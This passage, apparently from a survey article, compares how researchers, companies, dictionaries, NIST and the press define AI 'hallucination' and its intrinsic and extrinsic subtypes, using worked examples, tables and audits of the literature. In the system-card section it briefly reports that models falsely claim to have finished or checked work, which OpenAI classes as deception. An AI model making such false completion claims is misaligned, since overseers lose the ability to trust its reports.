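They illustrate the scheme with the Olympic Games:

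- Someone asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games of 2021. After the Paris Games of 2024 this is wrong, but it agrees with everything the model learned, so it is a failure of factuality only.
- In reply to the same question, a model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. This is an extrinsic hallucination.
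- A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris. The answer is true of the world, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Their main argument for separating the two failures is that they are judged by different standards and need different remedies. To judge factuality, an evaluator needs an authority outside the model, and people can disagree about which authority to trust or wait too long to update it. An evaluator can in principle judge hallucination from the input and the training data alone. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while retrieval can supply facts that the model lacks. A developer who mistook outdated answers for hallucinations might make the model more cautious when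 it needed newer information.

This is a good argument for measuring the two things separately, but a less convincing one for reserving the word "hallucination" for one of them, because the resulting definition excludes many answers that a user would regard as made up. Bang and colleagues say that content is not hallucinated if "any part of the training data" supports it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb because that claim is common in its training data. Edison improved the light bulb but was not its sole inventor. Huang and colleagues count the answer as an imitative falsehood, which is a kind of hallucination. Bang and colleagues, using the 2025 definition, would call it a factual error but not a hallucination. Anyone who took a low hallucination rate under that definition to mean that a model's answers were mostly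 true would be misled.

Evaluators often do not know exactly what a model was trained on, so Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia to write questions and check answers, assuming that most advanced models had seen it. They asked only about things the model should have been able to learn, a limit that a general factuality test does not need. However, a factuality test could also check answers against an encyclopedia.

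The definition also leaves open whether a statement has to conflict with the training data or merely be missing from them. One of Bang and colleagues' examples suggests that absence is enough. Asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, a model describes its collection of novels. They class this as extrinsic because the store is "absent from the training data". By the same reasoning, a model that correctly guessed the winner of an election held after its training ended would be hallucinating.

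Theorists have explicitly accepted that a new and true discovery would count as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates "if and only if" it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. This definition is convenient for proving theorems because it replaces the difficult question of what is true with a comparison between two sets of statements.

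The 2022 survey counted reproducing private email addresses and telephone numbers from training texts as a form of hallucination, because these details do not appear in the source input. Under the 2025 definition, a model that recited such an address in reply to a request with no source text would not be hallucinating, because the address is in its training data.

In 2025, Bang and colleagues defined intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the input "or is not supported by" it. The quoted phrase is the most disruptive part of their definitions. If a summary adds something the article does not mention, the addition is extrinsic in the 2022 sense but intrinsic in the 2025 sense. Most of the unsupported material that Maynez and colleagues' annotators found in news summaries would therefore move from extrinsic to intrinsic, including all the correct names and dates that BBC journalists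 had put in their introductions.

A false detail in a summary can fit both 2025 definitions, because it may lack support in the article and also conflict with the training data. The definitions don't settle which label applies. The benchmark avoids this problem by assigning whole tasks to each category. Its extrinsic tests give the model a question and no document, while the tests it recommends for intrinsic hallucination include source material. In effect, "extrinsic" now describes the task in which an error occurs rather than the error itself.

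### Five outputs under five definitions

The invented article about the Tarrow Bridge allows a direct comparison of the definitions. It reports that the bridge was built in 1921 and reopened on Monday after eight months of repairs. The first three outputs in the table come from summaries of this article, and the other two are answers to questions asked without a document. In one, a user asks whether they can drive across the bridge, and the model, whose training data end during the repairs, replies that it is closed. In the other, a user asks what to see nearby, and the model recommends a museum that does not exist.

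The last column uses "hallucination" in the everyday sense of a false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The 2020 and 2022 senses require a source, so the table treats the user's question as the source for the two answers, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* does.

| Output | 2020 sense | 2022 sense | 2025 sense | Huang and colleagues | Everyday sense |
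|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge closed on a Monday." (unconfirmed recombination) | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Only if it is false |
| "The bridge dates from 1912." (contradiction with a new date) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | No, it is true |
| "The bridge crosses the River Wen." (true addition) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | No, it is true |
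| "No, the bridge is closed for repairs." (outdated answer) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination | Factuality | Yes |
| "Visit the Tarrow Bridge Museum." (invented entity) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Factuality | Yes |

Two cells in the column for Huang and colleagues involve some interpretation, because their main example of unfaithfulness to supplied text is a contradiction. But they also describe a model that assumes a nurse is a woman when the text doesn't mention the nurse's gender, and they call this context inconsistency. Unsupported additions therefore seem to count as faithfulness hallucinations, and nothing in their definition exempts true additions. They are clearer about the outdated answer, listing answers that used to be correct among the failures that arise when a model's knowledge is out of date.

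Only the invented museum keeps the same label under the 2020, 2022 and 2025 definitions. The recombined Monday and the new date swap labels between 2020 and 2022, and the river's label changes in 2025. The outdated answer goes from extrinsic to not counting as a hallucination.

The column totals for the 2020 and 2022 senses are the same, at four extrinsic hallucinations and one intrinsic, even though the two senses disagree about two of the five outputs. Two research groups could therefore report identical totals while applying opposite labels to many of the same sentences. The 2025 sense gives three intrinsic hallucinations and one extrinsic. The examples were chosen to separate the definitions, so these proportions don't indicate how often the definitions disagree about real outputs. That depends on the task and on how often models make each kind of error.

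### When the citation does not match the definition

Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Weng, and Bang and colleagues all said they were departing from common usage and gave reasons, so even a reader who disagrees can see what they changed. A change is harder to notice when a paper attributes its own wording to someone else.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper on which OpenAI's statement rests, describes intrinsic hallucinations as those "that contradict the user's prompt". It cites Maynez and colleagues (2020) and Ji and colleagues (2022) for taxonomies that distinguish this type. The wording is a fair paraphrase of Ji and colleagues' survey if the prompt counts as the source, but not of Maynez and colleagues' paper, whose own examples of intrinsic hallucination do not contradict the article.

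The same passage then defines extrinsic hallucinations as those "which contradict the training data or external reality", without a citation. This definition differs from those in both works cited just before it. In the 2022 sense, an extrinsic statement is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Such a statement can even be true in the 2020 sense. A reader could easily assume that the citations cover both definitions.

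Kalai and colleagues' example of an intrinsic error also shows how unsettled the categories are. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They call this error intrinsic because the letters can be counted in the prompt itself. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) uses the categories of Zhang and colleagues and a nearly identical test, the number of ts in "Artificial Intelligence". It classifies a wrong count as fact-conflicting, and would call an answer input-conflicting if it described branches of AI instead of counting the ts.

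The phrase "training data or external reality" does little damage to the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because their theory assumes that the training data contain no errors. The theory connects writing with the easier task of recognizing whether a statement is valid. Apart from some correction terms, it shows that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid

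Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They note that others define hallucination as output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt, and say their result covers this definition too. If the training data are entirely true, they can't support a false statement, so every falsehood is also ungrounded. Ungrounded outputs are then at least as common as false ones, and any minimum rate of falsehoods is also a minimum rate of ungrounded outputs. But real training data contain mistakes, and a model that copies one produces a statement that is false but grounded, so in practice the two definitions can classify the same output differently.

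The general survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a similar phrase without such an assumption. It describes extrinsic hallucination as output that is "inconsistent with training data or reality". The outdated answer that the Tarrow Bridge is closed is consistent with the model's training data but not with reality. If inconsistency with either is enough, the answer is a hallucination, which Bang and colleagues wanted to deny. Yet Cossio's longer definition closely follows theirs, including the condition that the input can neither support nor refute the output, and then adds that the category involves things that "do not exist in reality".

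That survey also takes its examples from different traditions. One is the Parisian tiger, which Huang and colleagues used for claims about the world that nobody can verify. Another is a summary which adds that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. Ji and colleagues had used this statement as an example because a reader of the article could neither confirm it nor "assert that it is wrong", and they stressed that such statements might be true. The survey lists it with an imaginary tiger under a definition about unreal things, which makes it look like a fabrication.

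Cossio's intrinsic category is also broad. It includes a summary that gives a person's year of birth first as 1980, as in the article, and later as 1975. The summary contradicts both itself and the article, so the example doesn't show which contradiction makes it intrinsic. Ji and colleagues had already written that contradictions between a chatbot's own statements could count as intrinsic, but Zhang and colleagues had put self-contradiction in a separate category.

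Other papers keep the definition but change its meaning through their examples. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking, defines extrinsic hallucinations as information that the provided evidence cannot verify, then gives the example of a question-answering model that produces "entirely new (false) information". *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them as assertions that go beyond the input, and its example is a summary of an article about Paris which adds that the city has the largest rainforest in Europe. Neither definition requires an extrinsic statement to be false. False examples are legitimate, but a reader who remembers only the example will think "extrinsic" means "invented". By contrast, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey from October 2025, states that extrinsic hallucinations can be accurate.

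The definitions of the replacement categories have begun to change too. Zhang and colleagues define a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts what the model wrote earlier. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines it as one that contradicts "the contextual information provided by the user", which Zhang and colleagues would call input-conflicting. This is an easy mistake to make because "context" can refer to either the model's earlier output or the user's input.

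*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, similarly changes a category from Huang and colleagues. They had described it, rather unclearly, as output with facts that "can be grounded in real-world information, but present contradictions". Their example, which puts Gagarin on the Moon, shows that they meant contradictions with the facts. The survey instead describes responses that draw on real-world information "but contradict each other". On that reading, if a model put Gagarin on the Moon every time, its answers would fall outside the category because they would be consistent with each other.

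## How companies, dictionaries and the press use the word

While researchers were rewording the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, companies and journalists introduced the word "hallucination" to a much larger audience, mostly without that distinction. They usually use it to mean a false statement by a machine, and some add that the machine must sound confident. Some technical documents still use the older meaning, a departure from a source, because developers need to test whether a model reports a file's contents accurately.

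### From chatbot notices to a dictionary entry

In July 2021, Facebook AI (2021) announced BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that could search the internet. Earlier models, the company wrote, "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state incorrect information. (Some later accounts quote the definition as "confident statements that are not true", but that phrase isn't in the announcement.) This definition requires confidence and measures correctness against the world, without mentioning a source.

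In the announcement, Facebook AI also criticized older models for still placing the quarterback Tom Brady with the New England Patriots, although he had since won the Super Bowl with another team. It blamed this on memory that stays fixed after training, then described hallucination as a worse problem. But a model that confidently names Brady's old team is also confidently stating incorrect information, so the definition of hallucination covers that error too. In 2025, Bang and colleagues, some of them at the same company (by then called Meta), based their definition on the difference between the two problems.

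Facebook AI reported that the new chatbot had cut hallucinations "from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent", but didn't say what these were percentages of or what the evaluators had checked the statements against.

Meta's later warnings were worded differently. ITPro Today reported that before talking to BlenderBot 3 in 2022, users had to tick a box accepting that it was likely to make "untrue or offensive statements". That November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a warning under every output: "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." This warning does not mention truth, a source or confidence. According to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, one critic feared that two real researchers would collect citations for papers they had never written. The linguist Emily Bender found it "not surprising in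 the least" that the model's text was fluent and wrong. Meta withdrew Galactica after two days.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and journalists then had to explain the word to general readers. In August 2023, *Generative A.I.’s hallucination problem has companies contemplating* (Lazzaro, 2023), a newsletter from the business magazine Fortune, described the problem as generative AI tools that "make up information and write it as fact". Under this description the information has to be invented, so repeating a common error from the training data might not count. The model also has to present the information as fact, which is a weaker condition than sounding confident. OpenAI itself used the word in two ways in May 2023, for a tendency to invent facts when uncertain and for a model's logical mistakes.

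Cambridge English published *‘Hallucinate’ is Cambridge Dictionary’s Word of the Year 2023* on 15 November 2023. The dictionary's new sense, as quoted by the University of Cambridge (2023), is that when an artificial intelligence hallucinates, "it produces false information". The university's article says chatbots hallucinate "in a confident and sometimes believable manner", but the dictionary entry does not mention confidence.

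Under a literal reading of the entry, a summary that repeated the newspaper's wrong date for the Tarrow Bridge would be a hallucination and one that corrected it would not, which is the reverse of the 2020 sense. Dictionary entries are short and describe ordinary usage, so the lexicographers probably never considered such cases. Cambridge Dictionary (2023) said it chose the word because the new meaning "gets to the heart of why people are talking about AI".

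Dictionary.com chose the same word that year. Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023) reported that digital publications had used it 85% more often than in 2022 and look-ups on the site had risen by 46%. These figures are good evidence that the word was spreading, but not that the public understood it, since people often look up a word because they are unsure what it means.

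### What companies count as a hallucination now

In OpenAI's September 2025 post on hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues define the word in two ways. They first describe hallucinations as cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and a few lines later as plausible but false statements, with no mention of confidence. In their results, they equate the hallucination rate with the error rate, which counts every wrong answer, whether or not the model sounded sure of it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini answered 75% wrongly.

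Press reports changed the meaning further. Tom's Guide's *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times* apparently took its headline from the 26%, which describes a small model on one set of questions rather than ChatGPT in general use. That model attempted 48 of every hundred questions and got 26 wrong, more than half of those it attempted. The article's author had been brainstorming with ChatGPT when it began an irrelevant fantasy story, and defined hallucinations as moments when a chatbot "strays from the task". Huang and colleagues would call that a failure to follow instructions. The Decoder, an AI news site, did include the intrinsic and extrinsic categories from OpenAI's paper, describing the extrinsic kind simply as contradicting the real world.

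By 2026, OpenAI's public definition of hallucination no longer required the model to sound confident. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* defines hallucinations as responses "that are not factually accurate", and mentions only that ChatGPT might sometimes sound confident when it is wrong. The page's examples include wrong dates, invented citations and "overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions". The last example fits the definition badly, because an overconfident answer can still be correct.

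OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, measures hallucination in the everyday sense of factual error. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models and had the new model respond. The "response-level hallucination rate" is the share of responses containing any factual error, so a long answer with one wrong date counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. A second measure counts only responses that repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warned that the conversations were unusually difficult and that the rates don't describe normal use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items.

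Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, uses "hallucination" for two things that it measures separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, defines "input hallucination" as "hallucinating or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". The output is compared with the material the model was given, as it was for summaries in 2020, although a harmless addition that misrepresented nothing would presumably not count. Other AI models look for and score this behavior in about 4,100 simulated investigations. Anthropic uses "factual hallucinations" for a different measurement, which reports how often the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer when it has only its parametric knowledge.

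Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. On the factual questions, it declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Anthropic summarized the simulated investigations by saying that the model "hallucinates less than previously released models". This is accurate for those investigations, but a reader who applied the Cambridge definition to the factual test would conclude that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated more than Mythos 5.

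Both companies' hallucination figures also exclude a model's false reports that it has finished or checked work. Anthropic calls such a report a "false completion claim", and OpenAI classes it as a form of deception. Under Cambridge's definition, it would count as "false information".

The table compares the wording of these documents. The last column shows whether a true statement counts as a hallucination if it departs from a source.

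| Document | What counts | Reference standard | Confidence required | Departure from source enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook AI, 2021 | Confidently stated, incorrect information | World | Yes | No |
| Galactica warning, 2022 | Not defined | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Lazzaro, 2023 | Invented information written as fact | World | Partly | No |
| Cambridge entry, 2023 | False information from an AI | World | No | No |
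| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 post | False answers or statements | World | In one of two definitions | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Misrepresented inputs; wrong factual answers | Input; world | No | Yes, for inputs |
| OpenAI, 2026 system card | Any factual error in a response | World | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 help page | Factually inaccurate responses | World | No | No |

### Confabulation in official guidance

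The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". The generative AI volume of its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as one of twelve risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. NIST notes that people colloquially call such content hallucinations or fabrications.

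NIST's fuller explanation goes beyond this definition. It also counts as confabulations outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input" and outputs that contradict the model's earlier statements in the same context. These roughly match Zhang and colleagues' input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucinations, and neither has to be false or confident. "Confabulation" therefore still covers the source-based meaning of hallucination. One of NIST's examples is a summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. However, "diverge" is vague, so it is unclear whether a summary that added a true fact from the medical literature would diverge from the records.

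In a footnote, NIST reports that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" also compares software to a human mind, since it is a psychological term for filling gaps in memory with false details that the person believes. It is arguably a better comparison than "hallucination" for a system that produces a plausible answer when it lacks the right one, because the error isn't one of perception.

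HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, uses "confabulation" for something almost always undesired and considers hallucination "often a feature". It cited NIST for this distinction, but NIST treats the two words as names for the same thing. HITRUST also kept the word "hallucinated" in "hallucinated package squatting", an attack in which criminals publish malicious software under a name that AI models tend to invent.

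In a February 2026 update to *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), the audit firm BABL AI listed "hallucination" among the risk categories in NIST's final document, although NIST calls that category confabulation. NIST's own wording may also change. Its slides from March (NIST, 2026) list a revision of the wider framework that would remove references to misinformation, which the generative AI volume connects with confabulation.

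### Invented cases in court

Fabricated legal citations are the best-known practical example of hallucination. The University of Cambridge mentions a US law firm that used ChatGPT for research and then cited fictitious cases in court. The definitions disagree very little about such citations. A nonexistent case is false, unsupported by any document and almost certainly absent from the training data, so it resembles the invented Tarrow Bridge Museum, which counted as a hallucination under all five definitions. Anyone with access to a legal database can also check whether a case exists.

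Other citation errors are harder to classify. A model might cite a real case for something the court never decided. This is an input hallucination in Anthropic's terms if the lawyer had uploaded the judgment, and an ordinary factual error if not. A model might also rely on a judgment that a higher court has since overturned. That may be an outdated answer, which Bang and colleagues would not call a hallucination. Both errors could mislead a judge, but a search for nonexistent cases would catch neither.

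Calling invented court opinions "hallucinations" explains where they came from but leaves out what the lawyers who filed them did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing opinions invented by ChatGPT and standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed. Checking the citations would have been the lawyers' job whatever tool had produced them.

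### Objections to the metaphor

Critics object to the word partly because it seems to shift responsibility away from people. Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to make their models seem human and to deflect responsibility for false output. Meta's response to one incident offers some support for this. Its assistant had refused to discuss an attack in the news and sometimes denied that it had happened. The Decoder reported that Meta described hallucinations as an industry-wide problem, which makes a fault in one company's product sound like a general condition. But Meta also accepted some blame, admitting that it should have updated the assistant's answers sooner.

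A company can also try to avoid responsibility without using the word "hallucination". When a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer the wrong refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The case suggests that courts can assign responsibility whatever people call the error, but it doesn't show how the word affects customers who never go to court.

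Other critics think the word misdescribes the software. The computer scientist Mary Shaw calls its use "appalling" because it humanizes programs and makes plain errors sound like quirks. In January 2026, Bender and Nanna Inie criticized humanizing language about AI in general, and they later proposed "undesirable output" as a replacement for "hallucination". Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist quoted by the University of Cambridge, thinks "hallucinate" implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality", but he doesn't think its popularity shows that many people believe AI is sentient.

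At least one writer took the metaphor literally. *Meta AI often suffers from ‘hallucinations’, claims researchers*, an article on the minor technology site Stealth Optional, said that BlenderBot 3 could "detach from reality and go on imaginary journeys" and get caught in a fantasy whose false statements it believed. Surveys or experiments with readers would be needed to find out whether this misreading is common.

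Defenders of the word usually say that it is entrenched and that people understand it. Documents support the first claim. NIST's alternative has not replaced the word even in descriptions of NIST's own guidance, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic still used it as a heading for their tests. The second claim is less certain. A reader may understand that a chatbot can be wrong, which is the most important thing to know, without realizing that a "hallucination rate" might measure misreported files in one test and wrong answers from memory in another.

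In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) argued that warning the public mattered more than "debating the most precise terminology". His preferred verb, "lie", is also flawed because it usually implies an intention to deceive. "Undesirable output" avoids any comparison with people but is too broad to replace "hallucination", because it also covers insults, insecure code and answers in the wrong language.

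In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater propose the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a liar, who knows the truth and tries to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth, so even the models' true statements are true only by accident. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a related point. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he said that when a model produces something false, "it's just the LLM doing what it always does". Using a special word for false outputs can give the mistaken impression that a separate mechanism produces them.

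This is a reasonable point about how models generate text, but "bullshit" is a poor substitute for "hallucination" in evaluation. A term that covers all of a model's output, true and false alike, can't be used to compare the error rates of two models. The claim that models are indifferent to truth also fits recent models less well than it fitted the early ChatGPT. In the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and made roughly a third as many errors as o4-mini, while its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. This doesn't require the model to care about truth, but whether it answers evidently depends to some extent on how likely it is to be right.

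## Audits of papers and surveys of researchers

A few conflicting papers are enough to show that "hallucination" has several meanings. To measure how common each meaning is, researchers have to select a large set of papers by a fixed rule and record how each one uses the word. Four groups have done this since 2024, and two of them also surveyed researchers.

*Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, and surveyed 171 practitioners. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) collected definitions from fourteen databases, many of them medical. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) studied 64 experiments in which people judged whether a model had hallucinated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues,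 2026) classified 91 papers and surveyed 24 first authors, then tested methods for detecting and reducing hallucination.

| Audit | Selection rule | Period | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Keyword search of one archive; 164 papers found, 103 kept as relevant | Up to March 2024 | 44 papers (43%) define the term |
| Maleki and colleagues | Keyword searches of fourteen databases; 3,753 records found, 333 with a definition kept | January 2013 to October 2023 | No consistent definition |
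| Schmidtová and colleagues | Keyword screening of 12,418 papers from nine conferences and journals; 61 papers kept | 2019 to 2024 | 59 of 64 evaluations (92%) define the term |
| Kim and colleagues | Text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five conferences | 2021 to 2025 | 32 of 91 papers (35%) define it as a confident or plausible error |

### Why the counts disagree

In one audit, 43% of papers define hallucination, while in another, by Schmidtová and colleagues, 92% do. The way the audits selected papers probably explains much of the gap. Researchers who ask people to mark hallucinations have to tell them what to look for, so papers with human evaluations are unusually likely to contain a definition. Schmidtová and colleagues also counted very vague statements as definitions, including a scoring rule that gives 0 for "no stuff that is not factual".

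Of the 103 papers in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 87 measured hallucination. Only 44 defined it, so at least 43 measured it without defining it. A measure can serve as an unstated definition, as CHAIR does when it counts objects that a caption mentions but that are not in the picture, but readers then have to infer the meaning from the scoring procedure. The 87 papers used 25 different statistical measures and 18 datasets or models built for the purpose.

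Kim and colleagues, citing the published version of that audit, report that the share of papers that define the term has declined steadily since 2021. The 103 papers span several years, so each year's share is based on a small number of them. The decline could mean that authors became careless, or that they stopped defining a word they assumed everyone knew.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report 31 different frameworks for defining hallucination, but that count overstates the disagreement. They broke each definition into attributes, such as confidence, non-factuality and unfaithfulness to the input, and apparently treated each combination as a separate framework. Eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and two compatible definitions would count as different frameworks if only one of them mentioned that the output is fluent.

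They found that 29 papers followed an existing framework, and described the other 73% as defining the term loosely or inventing a definition. But that 73% includes the 59 papers with no explicit definition. If all 29 are among the 44 papers that define the term, about two-thirds of those 44 rely on an earlier definition, and more papers left the term undefined than invented a definition.

Maleki and colleagues kept only records that defined hallucination, so their audit can't show how many papers define it. They also counted definitions they inferred from a paper's references. Their searches varied by database. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, too many to read, so they required the exact phrases "AI hallucination" and "hallucination in AI", which left 89. Many technical papers refer to "language models" or "summarization" rather than "AI", so the Google Scholar search probably missed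 much of the research in which the intrinsic and extrinsic categories developed.

This audit's strength is its range. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but many afterwards. They also found disagreement within translation research, where different papers described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an inadequate translation can still be related to the original sentence. Their comparison between fields is less reliable, because they had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points from each group of definitions. However, they printed all 333 definitions in an appendix, so readers can check them.

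Kim and colleagues gave each paper one of four codes for its definition:

- 36 papers (40%) counted any factual error as a hallucination.
- 32 (35%) required a confident or plausible error.
- 19 (21%) required a departure from a supplied document or context.
- 4 (4%) required a logical inconsistency within a response.

Kim and colleagues had no code for papers that gave no definition or more than one. *HalluLens* received the code for any factual error, although Bang and colleagues explicitly say that a false answer is not a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. Another paper, whose title says it reduces both "factuality and faithfulness hallucinations", received the same code. Kim and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know how many other papers a second reader would have coded differently. "Confident or plausible" also combines two conditions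 that don't always occur together, since a model can give a plausible answer while saying that it is unsure.

Because they selected papers by title, the 21% probably understates how often researchers check outputs against a source. Much of the work on summaries uses "faithfulness", "factuality" or "consistency" in its titles rather than "hallucination". The rule would exclude *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, the paper that introduced the two categories, even if it had appeared a year later. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the source was by far the most common standard in human evaluations, while only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. However, their sample favors checks against the source, because 31 of the 64 evaluations concerned summaries.

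The second main figure from Kim and colleagues is that 23% of papers (21) treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from uncertainty estimation, which means scoring how unsure a model is, for example from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Their full list has 25 such papers (27%), but they had already set aside four that defined hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output. They also counted papers that acknowledged the distinction without applying it, so the share that applies it may be lower.

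A paper's definition of hallucination is also a poor guide to its method. Of the 32 papers on the list that define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, only 15 distinguish it from uncertainty.

### What researchers said when asked

For their survey, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues contacted faculty and graduate students at 15 universities chosen at random from a ranking of the top 100 in the United States. They also recruited people through social media and their own networks. They received 221 responses and considered 171 complete enough to use, although most of the percentages they report fit a total of 162. About three-quarters of respondents were academics. The results represent American university researchers better than researchers at companies or in other countries.

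More than 92% of respondents saw hallucination as a weakness of language models, and roughly 10% connected it with creativity. When asked for a better term, 54% either preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative to suggest, so the share who preferred the word is smaller than 54%.

"Fabrication" was the most popular alternative, and a few respondents chose "confabulation" because it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. The paper gives the figure for "fabrication" as 40.46% "among the remaining responses", which literally means about 18% of all respondents. Kim and colleagues cite 40.46% as the share of researchers who prefer "fabrication". The original wording allows either reading.

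Respondents also wrote their own definitions, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues sorted into 12 frameworks. Most concerned factual errors or unfaithfulness to the input, and fewer used the intrinsic and extrinsic categories. But another survey question described hallucinated content as factually incorrect or unrelated to the input, which may have influenced the definitions if respondents saw that question first, as the order of the results suggests. One respondent wanted to keep "hallucination" for factual errors and to call departures from instructions or context "inconsistency". This is almost the reverse of the 2020 usage, in which output was judged only against the source document.

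Kim and colleagues ran a narrower survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, collecting their answers before revealing the survey's hypotheses. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

With only 24 respondents, even a random sample of a large population would have the usual 95% margins of about 80% to 99% for the first answer and 7% to 36% for the second. The respondents were also volunteers, and authors who care about definitions may have been more willing to reply. Still, the gap between the two answers is too wide for sample size to explain. It suggests that many authors know of a distinction but don't make it in their papers, although it doesn't show that they were wrong to leave it out. A study of unsupported statements in summaries, for instance, may not need to measure the model's uncertainty.

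Kim and colleagues also asked which features matter most for classifying hallucinations, and let respondents choose several. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has, and 18 chose the cause of the error. Very few chose the type of task, although in practice that is what separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations in the 2025 sense.

### No count of the intrinsic and extrinsic senses

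The four audits measure disagreement about the umbrella term "hallucination." None of them counts how many papers use the 2020, 2022 or 2025 sense of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and no such count appears to exist elsewhere.

The codes used by Kim and colleagues don't distinguish the 2020 sense of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination from the 2022 sense. A summarization paper using either sense would count as defining hallucination as unfaithful output. Maleki and colleagues mention the two categories only briefly, as subtypes that some summarization researchers use.

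Narayanan Venkit and colleagues come closer, because their eight attributes include "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". They report that both are common in definitions for summaries and text written from data tables, while translation researchers mostly describe the extrinsic kind. But they don't say how many papers fall under either attribute, and their coding assumes a single meaning. In their history of the term, they credit Maynez and colleagues with the distinction and give the 2020 sense, but in their list of attributes they define an intrinsic output as one that contradicts the source, which is the 2022 sense. They don't comment on the change. The invented name "Nigel Goldsmith" would be extrinsic according to their history and intrinsic according to their list.

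The most direct evidence comes from Schmidtová and colleagues, who tried to record whether each evaluation required an output to contradict its reference standard or only to lack support from it. This is the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic in the 2022 sense. They gave no figures but concluded that the papers were "generally vague" about it. If they are right, a count of intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations would leave many papers unclassified.

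Another group could still count how many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in each sense by adding a column to the annotations that Schmidtová and colleagues have published. The coders would have to read each paper's examples as well as its definitions, since the two don't always match, as the "Roger Nadal" example from Ji and colleagues shows.

### Why definitions spread unexamined

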